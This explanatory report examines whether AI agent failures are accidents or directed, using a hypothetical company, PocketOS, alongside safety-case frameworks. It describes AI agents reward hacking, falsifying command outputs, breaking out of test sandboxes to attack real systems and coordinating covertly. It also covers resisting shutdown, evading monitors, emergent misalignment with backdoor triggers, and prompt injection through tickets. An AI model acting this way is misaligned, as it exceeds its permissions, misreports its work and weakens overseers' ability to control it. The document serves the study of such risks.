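In the 3/n rule, n is the number of independent trials, so systematic faults are a problem for the rule even without misalignment or manipulation. Suppose PocketOS's testers wrote 300 scenarios and produced 1,000 versions of each by changing names and dates. If the agent handled every version of a scenario the same way, the company would effectively have run only 300 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be one in 100. If results within a scenario had a correlation of only 0.1, the 300,000 runs would be worth roughly 3,000 independent ones, and the bound would be about one in 1,000.

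Misalignment and manipulation make copies of a model even more likely to fail together during use. Ten thousand copies of a misaligned model share the same aim, so many of them may act at once when an opportunity arises. An instruction planted in a help page could mislead every agent that reads the page that afternoon. An overseer could treat all the copies as one component and ask how much harm they could do together before somebody stopped them.

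One way IEC 61508 accounts for common-mode failures is the beta factor, the share of a part's failures that also disable its duplicate. With a beta factor of 5%, two checks that each miss 1% of failures will both miss about one in 1,700, instead of the one in 10,000 expected if their misses were independent.

Engineers can estimate the beta factor for sensors or valves from experience and from how well they have separated the equipment. It is much harder to estimate for AI models that check one another, whose errors are often correlated, and it is of little use when someone causes the failure deliberately. In PocketOS's safety case, an attacker who planted an instruction in a ticket would raise the chance of a wrong delete command from one in 100,000 to whatever share of such tickets the agent obeyed. If the agent could answer the confirmation request itself, that step would give no protection.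 If the backups were on the same volume, as they were in April, they would be deleted with it. The calculated risk of one in 500 million could become a near certainty with no change to the equipment.

Redundancy still helps when the added layer, such as a restricted token or a separate backup, is beyond the reach of whatever defeated the others. The safety case then has to show that the layer is really separate. The evidence comes from inspecting permissions and trying to break them, because a count of past failures is weak evidence of separation.

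### Rates that go out of date

A component's failure rate is useful because the next component from the factory will be much like the last. AI models change more from one version to the next. Pogorelec reports that in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment for running a model), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5. This twelvefold drop is an improvement, but it also means that neither version's rate would have been much use for predicting the other's.

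The checks go out of date too, because a safety case that relies on a monitor depends on the monitor's detection rate, which developers measure on existing models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December findings, conclude that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One of these properties is that models write out their reasoning. Without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The best of the models AISI had tested earlier managed problems worth about six minutes. AISI also found that, when a monitor saw only the models' actions, recent models got past it more often than earlier ones did.

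Developers nevertheless have to use the past to some extent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that experience with the company's earlier models suggests that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely in the current ones. This experience is reasonable evidence because successive models share much of their training, but it would be weak on its own, since a new ability can let a model act on an old tendency for the first time. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that it had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

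Rates of manipulation can change overnight without any change to the model. An agent that resisted every planted instruction last month may follow a new one published tomorrow. A safety case can allow for this with an expiry date and a list of events that void it earlier, such as a new version, wider permissions, or a newly published attack that works.

### Attackers who respond to the defence

Security planners have tried to extend probabilistic methods to attackers by estimating how likely an attack is. A common formula multiplies three numbers:

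risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

*Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks* (Cox, 2008) argues that the formula in its title can mislead planners about where to spend money. Threat is the probability of an attack on a given target, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the resulting loss. These numbers are partly subjective, and the formula ignores correlations between them. More fundamentally, an intelligent attacker considers the defences before choosing a target, so threat is not a fixed property of the target.

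Suppose a powerful token is exposed on half of all days, and an attacker who can see when it is exposed attacks only then. Average threat and average vulnerability are both one half, so the formula, which multiplies them, predicts a successful attack on a quarter of days. Because the two are correlated, the attacker succeeds on half of all days.

An attacker's ability to switch targets can change which defense is best. Suppose a company expects one attack this year on one of its two databases. Losing A would cost $1 million and losing B $900,000. Every past attack aimed at A, so the company puts the threat to A at 100% and to B at zero. It can afford either a lock that makes A completely safe or backups that halve the loss from either database. By the formula, the lock reduces the expected loss to zero and the backups only to $500,000, so the company buys the lock. The attacker notices the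 lock and deletes B instead, and the company loses $900,000.

Cox still recommended quantitative models, but ones in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then picks the defence with the best result. Standard game theory usually assumes that each side knows a good deal about the other's aims and beliefs. *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) relaxes that assumption. The defender treats the attacker's aims, beliefs and resources as uncertain, and works out how each plausible attacker would respond to each defence. The defender then weights those attackers by how likely they are to get a probability for each attack, and compares expected losses in the ordinary way.

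In the example, the company might think an attacker who met the lock would have a 70% chance of switching to B and a 30% chance of giving up. The lock then leaves an expected loss of $630,000. The backups leave $500,000, because A remains the more valuable target. The company should buy the backups, and it does not need a precise estimate, because they are the better choice whenever the chance of a switch is above about 56%.

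A safety case can still use probabilities when someone chooses the failures, as long as those probabilities depend on the defence. Adversarial risk analysis works best when the defender knows something about who might attack. For example, a company can assume that a thief wants money and estimate what its data would sell for. A developer knows far less about a misaligned model, whose aims are unknown by definition, and a wrong guess about those aims could leave out the attack that matters. The developer could still use the method to find defences that look good under many different guesses.

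### What AI safety cases argue instead

Developers of advanced AI have mostly not tried to multiply failure rates. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out an early framework with four kinds of argument:

- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- Control: the system might be able to, but the measures around it would prevent it.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause a catastrophe despite those measures, but it will not.
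- Deference: other AI advisers, whom the developers have good reason to trust, judge the system to be safe.

Inability and control arguments assume the worst about the model's aims, so they can cover both misalignment and manipulation. For PocketOS, a control argument would be that an agent with a read-only token cannot delete anything, whoever or whatever prompted it to try. A trustworthiness argument depends much more on how the model behaves in tests, so evaluation awareness weakens it the most. A deference argument relies on the judgment of advisers, who may share the system's errors.

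In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that covers scheming, the covert pursuit of aims the developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. It then argued from test results that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

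*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the findings of six outside reviewers, who each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They praised its clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish it, but they could not tell exactly what it covered. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers had to supply their own threshold, such as losses above $1 billion from a single incident. "Internal deployment" might have meant deployment to a few research teams or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether the case covered mistakes, or a person misusing a model that was also scheming.

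The reviewers' sharpest objection was that accidents can cause severe harm without any stealth. DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both accidents required only privileged access to important systems and a failure of the ordinary controls.

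CrowdStrike is a much better example than Knight Capital, whose loss falls short of the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold. The CrowdStrike case suggests that "top human-level stealth" is too high a requirement, though it doesn't prove that a misaligned model could do the same on purpose, since someone might notice a change that looked suspicious. A safety case that considers only a scheming model can therefore overlook a kind of failure that has already caused a disaster by accident.

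The reviewers also described how one model could weaken a company's defences in ways a later model could exploit. A misaligned model might do this deliberately, or staff might let the defences decay because they had come to rely on AI. In both situations, the developer cannot assess a new model without considering the effects of earlier ones. The reviewers added that an inability case needs to state what would invalidate it, because it depends on models lacking certain abilities, many of which developers are deliberately building.

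The confirmation step in PocketOS's safety case might rely on a person, whom a model can manipulate. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) adapts Clymer and colleagues' framework to a model that tries to manipulate its developer's staff by deceiving, persuading, bribing or threatening them. (A manipulated model is the reverse case, in which someone else misleads the model.) A reviewer who misses 1% of accidental bad changes may miss far more when the model making them has studied what persuades that reviewer, and the model may give a second reviewer the same persuasive explanation.

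In Dassanayake and colleagues' control argument, the company monitors conversations between the model and company staff for signs of manipulation, limits what the model can tell staff and how, and trains staff and strengthens procedures to resist manipulation. They expected inability arguments to be enough for the models of 2025, but thought developers would need control arguments as abilities grew and trustworthiness arguments after that. They considered the methods for showing trustworthiness largely inadequate. They cited evaluation awareness as a reason to doubt honeypots, and noted that training logs that record a developer penalising deception cannot prove that the model will be honest in use.

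Anthropic's risk report combines several of these approaches. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company would probably prevent or limit catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment. It treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, and makes a separate claim about deliberately engineered misalignment. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Such a case leads to a verbal rating, and getting from the data to the rating takes a lot of judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk remains low, but complains that developers' decisions in marginal cases still come down to "vibes".

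Feakins and colleagues object that most AI safety cases start too late. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and test flights without crashes are only part of the evidence. In their view, AI developers too often test a finished model, find nothing alarming and base the safety case on that result. They want the safety case to be based on a risk assessment and to run from the first design decisions until the system is retired. They also criticise a published template that uses test evidence to support a claim that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks, without an argument connecting the two.

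This is close to how IEC 61508 treats systematic faults, and it suits a misaligned model better than a failure rate does, because the defect arises in training. A developer could, for example, record which parts of training might have rewarded deception and what it did about them. The record would help a reviewer, but its value is limited while nobody knows how reliably a given change in training prevents an unintended aim. It would help less against outsiders, who can find new inputs after the developer has finished. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have traditionally been separate, despite attempts to combine them.

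### The parts that carry over

The list of losses and the definition of how much harm is acceptable also apply to a misaligned or manipulated model, because car-rental firms lose the same bookings whatever caused the deletion. The description of the system, including who holds which permissions, carries over too, as does the practice of stating each claim, linking it to evidence by an explicit argument, and searching for defeaters.

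Disks wear out at the same rate whether or not the model has a hidden aim, so PocketOS can keep its figures for random hardware failures, provided it assesses deliberate attacks on the hardware separately.

The same monitoring equipment can detect both random faults and adversarial behaviour. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as a way to detect a system that makes mistakes, attempts unauthorised actions or pursues a strategy nobody approved. But the company needs separate detection rates for faults and for adversarial behaviour, because a monitor that catches 99% of accidental deletions may catch very few deletions by an agent that knows what the monitor looks for.

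Evidence about recovery from accidents also applies to deliberate deletion if whoever deletes the data can't reach the backups. Suppose PocketOS moves its backups to a separate account. It estimates a 10% chance in a year that someone, or the agent itself, deliberately deletes the live volume, and a 5% chance that whoever does so also reaches the backups. If the backups aren't reached, the restore drills are still good evidence, and they show that recovery fails 2% of the time. The chance of losing the bookings deliberately is then 10% × (5% + 95% × 2%), or about 0.7% a year, in addition to the 2% from accidents. The 10% and the 5% have to come from studying possible attackers, the model's behavior and the company's permissions, because clean trials on ordinary tasks can't provide them, however many are run.

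## Do AI failures today look random or directed, and can an overseer tell?

An overseer has to sort past failures by cause before estimating separate rates for accidents and chosen failures. Some researchers try to do this by measuring how much a model's mistakes vary when it repeats a task. Others study individual incidents for signs of what the model was trying to do.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

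Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance measures how widely the results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error. It is 0 if every run goes wrong in the same way and 1 if all the error comes from variance.

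Suppose an agent reads the same support ticket 1,000 times. It should never delete the live volume, but does so 400 times. If a deletion scores 1 and any other run scores 0, the average is 0.4 and the right score is 0, so bias² is 0.16. The variance is 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. The error is the sum of the two, 0.4, and its incoherence is the share that comes from variance, 60%.

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version of the split that compares probabilities. Under this version, a model that is wrong every time can still count as inconsistent, because it may pick different wrong options in different runs.

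The experiments tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all well behind today's best models. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. In every setting, the models' errors became more incoherent as they reasoned longer or took more actions.

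Harder questions take more reasoning, but difficulty can't fully explain why longer reasoning goes with more incoherent errors. Hägele and colleagues split the runs of each question at the median length, so both groups faced the same questions. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were substantially more incoherent.

Model size had a mixed effect. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, consistency stayed the same or fell as size increased, though this trend was noisy. In another experiment, small models learned to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

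Averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged. In the deletion example, averaging eight scores would cut the variance from 0.24 to 0.03, but the bias² of 0.16 would remain. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is often impractical for agents, whose actions can be irreversible. An overseer could compare eight proposed commands before carrying one out, but averaging could not reverse a deletion that had already happened.

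Critics objected to the word "incoherence", which the first version used without qualification. Because the measure is a ratio, a model that almost never fails can count as highly incoherent, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. The critics also thought the paper overstated the effect of size, since larger models' errors were mostly as consistent as smaller models' errors, or more so. A small model that fails to imitate a mathematical procedure lacks ability, so its failure is poor evidence about whether a capable model would pursue a goal of its own.

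Hägele and colleagues agreed that the term was confusing. They had measured only whether a model's errors agree across runs, not how many errors it makes or whether its errors within one run point the same way. They changed the term to "error-incoherence" and revised their summary. They now call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent, and present their results as "a piece of evidence" that future failures may resemble industrial accidents. They add that coherent pursuit of badly chosen training goals remains a problem.

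They defended the method, arguing that measured trends across model sizes are a better guide to very capable systems than thought experiments are. They also argued that a scheming model would show up as bias, because it would steer consistently towards its own preferred outcome.

### Rare sabotage and consistent mistakes

A scheming model shows up as bias only if it acts consistently in the runs that somebody measures. If a failure either happens or doesn't, and happens with probability p, then bias² is p², variance is p(1 - p), and the error is p. Its incoherence is therefore simply 1 - p:

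| Deletions in 1,000 runs | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 400 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000999 | 0.001 | 99.9% |

An agent that deliberately sabotaged one run in 1,000 would have an incoherence of 99.9%, the same as one that erred at random equally often. If a phrase in a ticket triggered the sabotage, repeating that ticket would reduce the incoherence to zero, but the testers would first have to include a ticket with that phrase. A model trying to avoid detection might also act unpredictably on purpose, for the same reason that an overseer chooses audits at random.

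Consistent errors can occur without intent. An agent that always takes an old label to mean "staging" would delete the volume every time and have an incoherence of zero. This is an ordinary systematic fault, although Hägele and colleagues associate errors dominated by bias with misalignment.

They divide bias further into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developer wanted. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, which had clear right answers, but worry that it would dominate wherever developers specify the objective badly. Most of the agent failures that companies and testers reported in 2026 are closer to the case of a badly specified objective.

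### How often agents cheat

An agent engages in reward hacking when it earns credit by a route its designers did not intend. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. With further figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), the results include:

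| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, so a single failure rate for "AI agents" would be little use to an overseer. The averages also don't show how consistently a model cheats. A model could reach 8% by cheating in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23, or by cheating in 8% of the runs of every scenario. The incoherence would be zero in the first case and 92% in the second.

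The rates do not identify a cause either. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and filed no report. It may have wrongly assumed that nobody needed the file, as the PocketOS agent assumed about its volume, or it may have put finishing the task ahead of another team's work.

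Some of the cheating that AISI found in cybersecurity tests is harder to explain as ignorance of the rules. The institute counted an action as cheating if it went beyond the task's stated scope or broke an explicit rule, and it did not prompt any model to cheat. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five models cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. The Decoder, a technology news site, described how GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out.

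### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of the company's isolated test environments and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. Agents that should have worked separately left each other messages in the names of folders on a shared server. They used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to get into further systems.

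OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four kinds of misalignment that contributed to the incident: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. The company also blamed its failure to apply its usual safeguards to these tests. It later found that the instructions and software it uses for customers could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests.

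The incident was far from random. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before July. Those 198 were about 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved.

Most agents already had the right flag but mistakenly believed that OpenAI's automatic scorer would also check how they had found it. They were pursuing a goal when they spent days trying to get round this check, but it did not exist, so the work did not improve their scores.

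*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the message board to help each other cheat, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The motive they gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it.

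The agents also looked for ways to falsify records of what they had done. More than 7% of the transcripts contained deliberately false command outputs, although the ones the investigators saw were tests that a reader would easily notice. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In one of the worst exceptions, an agent submitted malicious code with a misleading description. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases that combine overreach and deception, but none in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence.

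OpenAI quotes some agents that called the activity unethical and left. Another paused because it had no permission to attack a real company, but continued when a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. In that case, one model manipulated another. The agents also got in each other's way, but despite this inconsistency, the group carried out an intrusion that lasted for days.

Anthropic at first put more weight on human error when explaining its own incidents. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concluded in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than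 a failure of alignment, because the models had believed their targets were part of the exercise.

By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident and withdrawn that explanation. It now attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and to recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in order to complete a task. It acknowledged that it had drawn overly strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude said about them. It still found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task or of attempts to evade oversight.

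In many of these cases, the agents were trying to pass a test, and harm to others was a side effect. Cheating to fool a scorer is still a chosen failure, because the agent picks it to get past a check. An overseer who looked only for hostility towards people would miss it.

### Testing explanations by changing the situation

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI, warns against inferring too much from striking transcripts. It compares research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers relied heavily on anecdotes and readily saw human abilities in the animals. Herbert Terrace, who raised a chimpanzee called Nim, concluded from video recordings that Nim often repeated what his teachers had just signed. Summerfield and colleagues call for clearer theories and for control conditions, which let researchers compare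 behaviour with and without the suspected cause.

A control experiment can greatly change how a model's resistance to shutdown is interpreted. Palisade Research, which investigates dangerous AI behaviour, had reported that some models disabled a script meant to shut them down while they were solving mathematics problems, which looks like self-preservation. In 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same set-up and found that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When they stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority, Gemini and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting.

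This is good evidence that ambiguous instructions caused the resistance in those models, but it does not show the same for other models. Palisade later reported that several models, including Grok 4, sometimes interfered with the shutdown even when explicitly instructed not to.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran a broader test of the same kind, giving 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and for four models the instructions increased cheating in some cases.

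Cheating may have fallen because the model had misunderstood the rules, or because the threat of failure deterred a model that had understood them all along. The drop is therefore an upper limit on how much of the cheating unclear instructions caused in this test.

Anthropic used a more precise method on its own incidents. It restarted each model from points within the original run, in some cases after editing the evidence in front of it, and observed whether its actions changed:

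| Model | Original behaviour | Behaviour in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed | Continued despite clearer signs that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | Attacked much less often when clues indicated that nobody had authorised it |
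| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated systems, then stopped after concluding that they were real | Continued the attack in most reruns |

The results suggest that Opus 4.7 made a careless assumption about permission. They are evidence against an honest mistake by Mythos 5, because better evidence should have corrected such a mistake. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the preceding history were also much more likely to recognise them as real. The internal model's good conduct in July was partly luck, which nobody could have learned from the original run alone.

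Reading a model's reasoning is less reliable than these experiments. Anthropic tried a new monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript and found that the model's repeated claims about a simulation had persuaded the monitor too. But the experiments are also limited, because a model may behave better if it recognises the rerun as a test. Anthropic also tried to read Mythos 5's internal activity, but found only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state.

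### Narrow faults with broad effects

Even convincing evidence that a model is malicious does not show that anyone intended it to be. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a set of selected questions, whereas the original model never did.

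The model did not develop this broader problem when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the code alone was not enough to cause it. In another version, the researchers trained the model to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Its harmful answers to other questions then also appeared only with the trigger, so a test without it would have found almost none of them.

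Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues later produced the same effect with bad medical advice, even in a model with half a billion parameters. OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour could largely reverse it. Deliberate cheating may spread in a similar way. InternetUA mentions research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

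If each answer counts as either harmful or harmless, a question that gets a harmful answer 20% of the time has an incoherence of 80%. A measure of consistency would therefore suggest that this model's failures are mostly accidental, while someone reading its worst answers would suspect a hostile aim. The failures came from a systematic fault in the training data, but the model is also misaligned, so correcting the data for the next model would not make this one safe.

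### Acting on a 2% suspicion

When an overseer cannot establish why an AI behaved as it did, probability theory can still show how much that behaviour should change their mind. Suppose PocketOS discovers that an agent has deleted a log of its own mistakes. The company thinks that one such agent in 1,000 has an aim that would lead it to hide its mistakes, and that agents with this aim are 20 times as likely to delete the log as those without it.

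Out of a million agents, 1,000 would have the aim. If 20% of those deleted the log, that would be 200 agents. Of the other 999,000, 1%, or 9,990, would delete it by mistake. The chance that an agent that deleted its log had the aim is therefore 200 / 10,190, or about 2%.

In terms of odds, the calculation is

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio = (1 / 999) × 20 ≈ 0.02

The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. The same behaviour would raise an estimate of 1% to about 17%, but an estimate of 0.01% to only about 0.2%.

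Good starting estimates of the share of agents with a hidden aim are scarce. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 user reports, with 43.4% labeled "overeagerness" and 0.4% labeled "hidden backdoors". These percentages don't measure how common hidden aims are, because people rarely report an agent that behaved well, nobody has verified the reports, and a language model assigned the labels.

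The figure of 20 is also hard to justify, because nobody has a large collection of models with confirmed hidden aims. Researchers can train such models on purpose and compare them with normal ones, but a naturally misaligned model might behave differently. Two independent pieces of evidence, each 20 times more likely with intent than without it, would raise the probability of intent from one in 1,000 to about 29%. Repeated incidents add less when they share a cause. If fifty copies of one agent delete their logs after reading the same confusing instruction, that is closer to one piece of evidence than to fifty.

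A controlled test would provide more evidence. The company could run the agent again with a clear instruction to keep its logs. Suppose this instruction stops the deletions 95% of the time if the cause was confusion, and half the time if the agent has the aim, perhaps because the agent suspects a test. Continued deletions would then raise the probability that it has the aim from 2% to about 17%. If the deletions stopped, the probability would fall only to about 1%.

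At a probability of 2%, the best response depends on what each option costs. Suppose leaving an agent with such an aim in place would cost the company $10 million. The expected loss is then about $196,000, so a $50,000 precaution that prevents the loss is worth buying. Withdrawing the model, at a cost of $500,000, would be worthwhile only if the probability were at least 5%. If withdrawal is the only effective precaution, the company could run the test first and withdraw the model only if the deletions continued. That would reduce its expected cost to about $128,000, which makes the test worth nearly $70,000.

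Safeguards that work whatever the cause, such as restricted permissions and separate copies of the logs, make sense before anyone has diagnosed the failure. The company can also save the exact inputs and model version so that investigators can search for planted instructions and repeat the run on other hardware in case a flipped bit was responsible. Network isolation can also work whatever the cause. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents in its tests would have occurred, however the models reasoned, if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

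Other responses help only if the diagnosis is right. If PocketOS treated a deliberate deletion as confusion, it might rewrite an instruction and restore the agent's permissions. It might also train the agent not to delete logs, which could remove the visible behaviour but leave the aim intact. If it treated confusion as a hidden aim, it could lose a useful agent and still leave the confusing instruction in place for the next agent. If an outsider's ticket had caused the deletion, replacing the model would achieve little, since the attacker could send the same ticket to the new model.

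## How do developers, standards and governments draw the line?

PocketOS could investigate the cause of a deletion after it happened, but developers, standards bodies and governments have to sort causes in advance, because the categories determine which defences a company builds, which rules apply and who is responsible for a failure. They separate error from adversarial intent in different ways, and they disagree most about how to classify a misaligned model.

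### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a system at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They consider only severe harm, meaning incidents big enough to harm humanity significantly. They sort risks by who, if anyone, is the adversary:

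| Risk area | What happens | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user gets the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. | The user |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. | The AI system |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without realising it. | Nobody |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or systems interact harmfully, and no single one is at fault. | Nobody |

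The distinction between misuse and misalignment is meant to group dangers that call for similar defences. To prevent misuse, a developer restricts access to dangerous abilities and protects the model from theft. To deal with misalignment, it tries to train the model well, then limits and monitors the model as it would an untrusted employee.

Shah and colleagues leave mistakes to standard safety engineering. They argue that, without an adversary, practices such as testing should work about as well on an AI system's mistakes as on people's, and that severe harm from human mistakes is already extremely unlikely. Where a developer does expect adversaries, defences strong enough to stop them should also stop mistakes. Anderson and Needham hinted at this last argument as a reason to merge error and intent, whereas Shah and colleagues use it to justify setting mistakes aside.

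The paper still lists four measures against mistakes:

- Make the system more capable, since mistakes come from a lack of ability or information.
- Keep it out of situations where a few wrong actions could cause severe harm, such as decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- Use a shield, which verifies that each action is safe before it takes effect. An AI system for cooling data centres had one.
- Deploy it in stages, starting where the stakes are low, as developers of self-driving cars do.

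Greater capability is a doubtful remedy, because it makes mistakes rarer but also makes a misaligned model more dangerous.

Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment from mistakes by whether a system causes harm "knowingly", a word they interpret very broadly. A system counts as knowing about a harm if the reason for the harm lies in the system or its training and the system could in principle predict the harm. It doesn't have to be able to state that reason if a probe could detect it in the system's internal activity. A model that marks down loan applicants from minority groups is therefore misaligned, while a system that jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral has made a mistake.

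By this test, the PocketOS agent made a mistake if nothing available to it indicated that the volume was live. If its internal activity indicated that the volume might be live and the agent deleted it anyway, the deletion would count as misalignment, even without a hidden aim. The test would also reclassify many systematic faults as misalignment.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their areas overlap and leave gaps. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help steal its own weights, in which case they would combine the defences against misalignment and misuse. The planted support ticket is harder to place. Misuse means harm that a user intends, but the agent's user is PocketOS and the attacker is a stranger. If the agent does not realise that the instruction is harmful, the deletion looks like a mistake, but the argument for handling mistakes with ordinary engineering depends on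 there being no adversary.

### Whether mistakes are less dangerous

Shah and colleagues expect mistakes to be significantly less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm. Some of the difference comes from their broad definition of "knowingly", under which fewer failures count as mistakes. They also concede that severe harm from human error is rare partly because they set such a high bar for "severe".

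The human record is less reassuring if it includes near misses. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles because its satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Shah and colleagues do make exceptions for military uses, where competition might lead governments to deploy AI despite the risks, and for research that produces a dangerous technology before anyone understands the danger. Another weakness of the comparison with people is that thousands of copies of a model can make the same mistake at once.

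Mistakes are also far more common than deliberate harm. Suppose agents make a million mistakes for every deliberate harmful act, and a deliberate act is 1,000 times as likely to end in severe harm. Mistakes would still cause 1,000 times as many severe outcomes as deliberate acts.

The ranking is most plausible for disasters that require many steps in the same direction, which a misaligned model could take on purpose and a confused one would take only by chance. It is much less plausible for harm that requires one step, such as deleting a database. That harm is far below the paper's threshold, but most companies that use agents have to worry about losses of that size.

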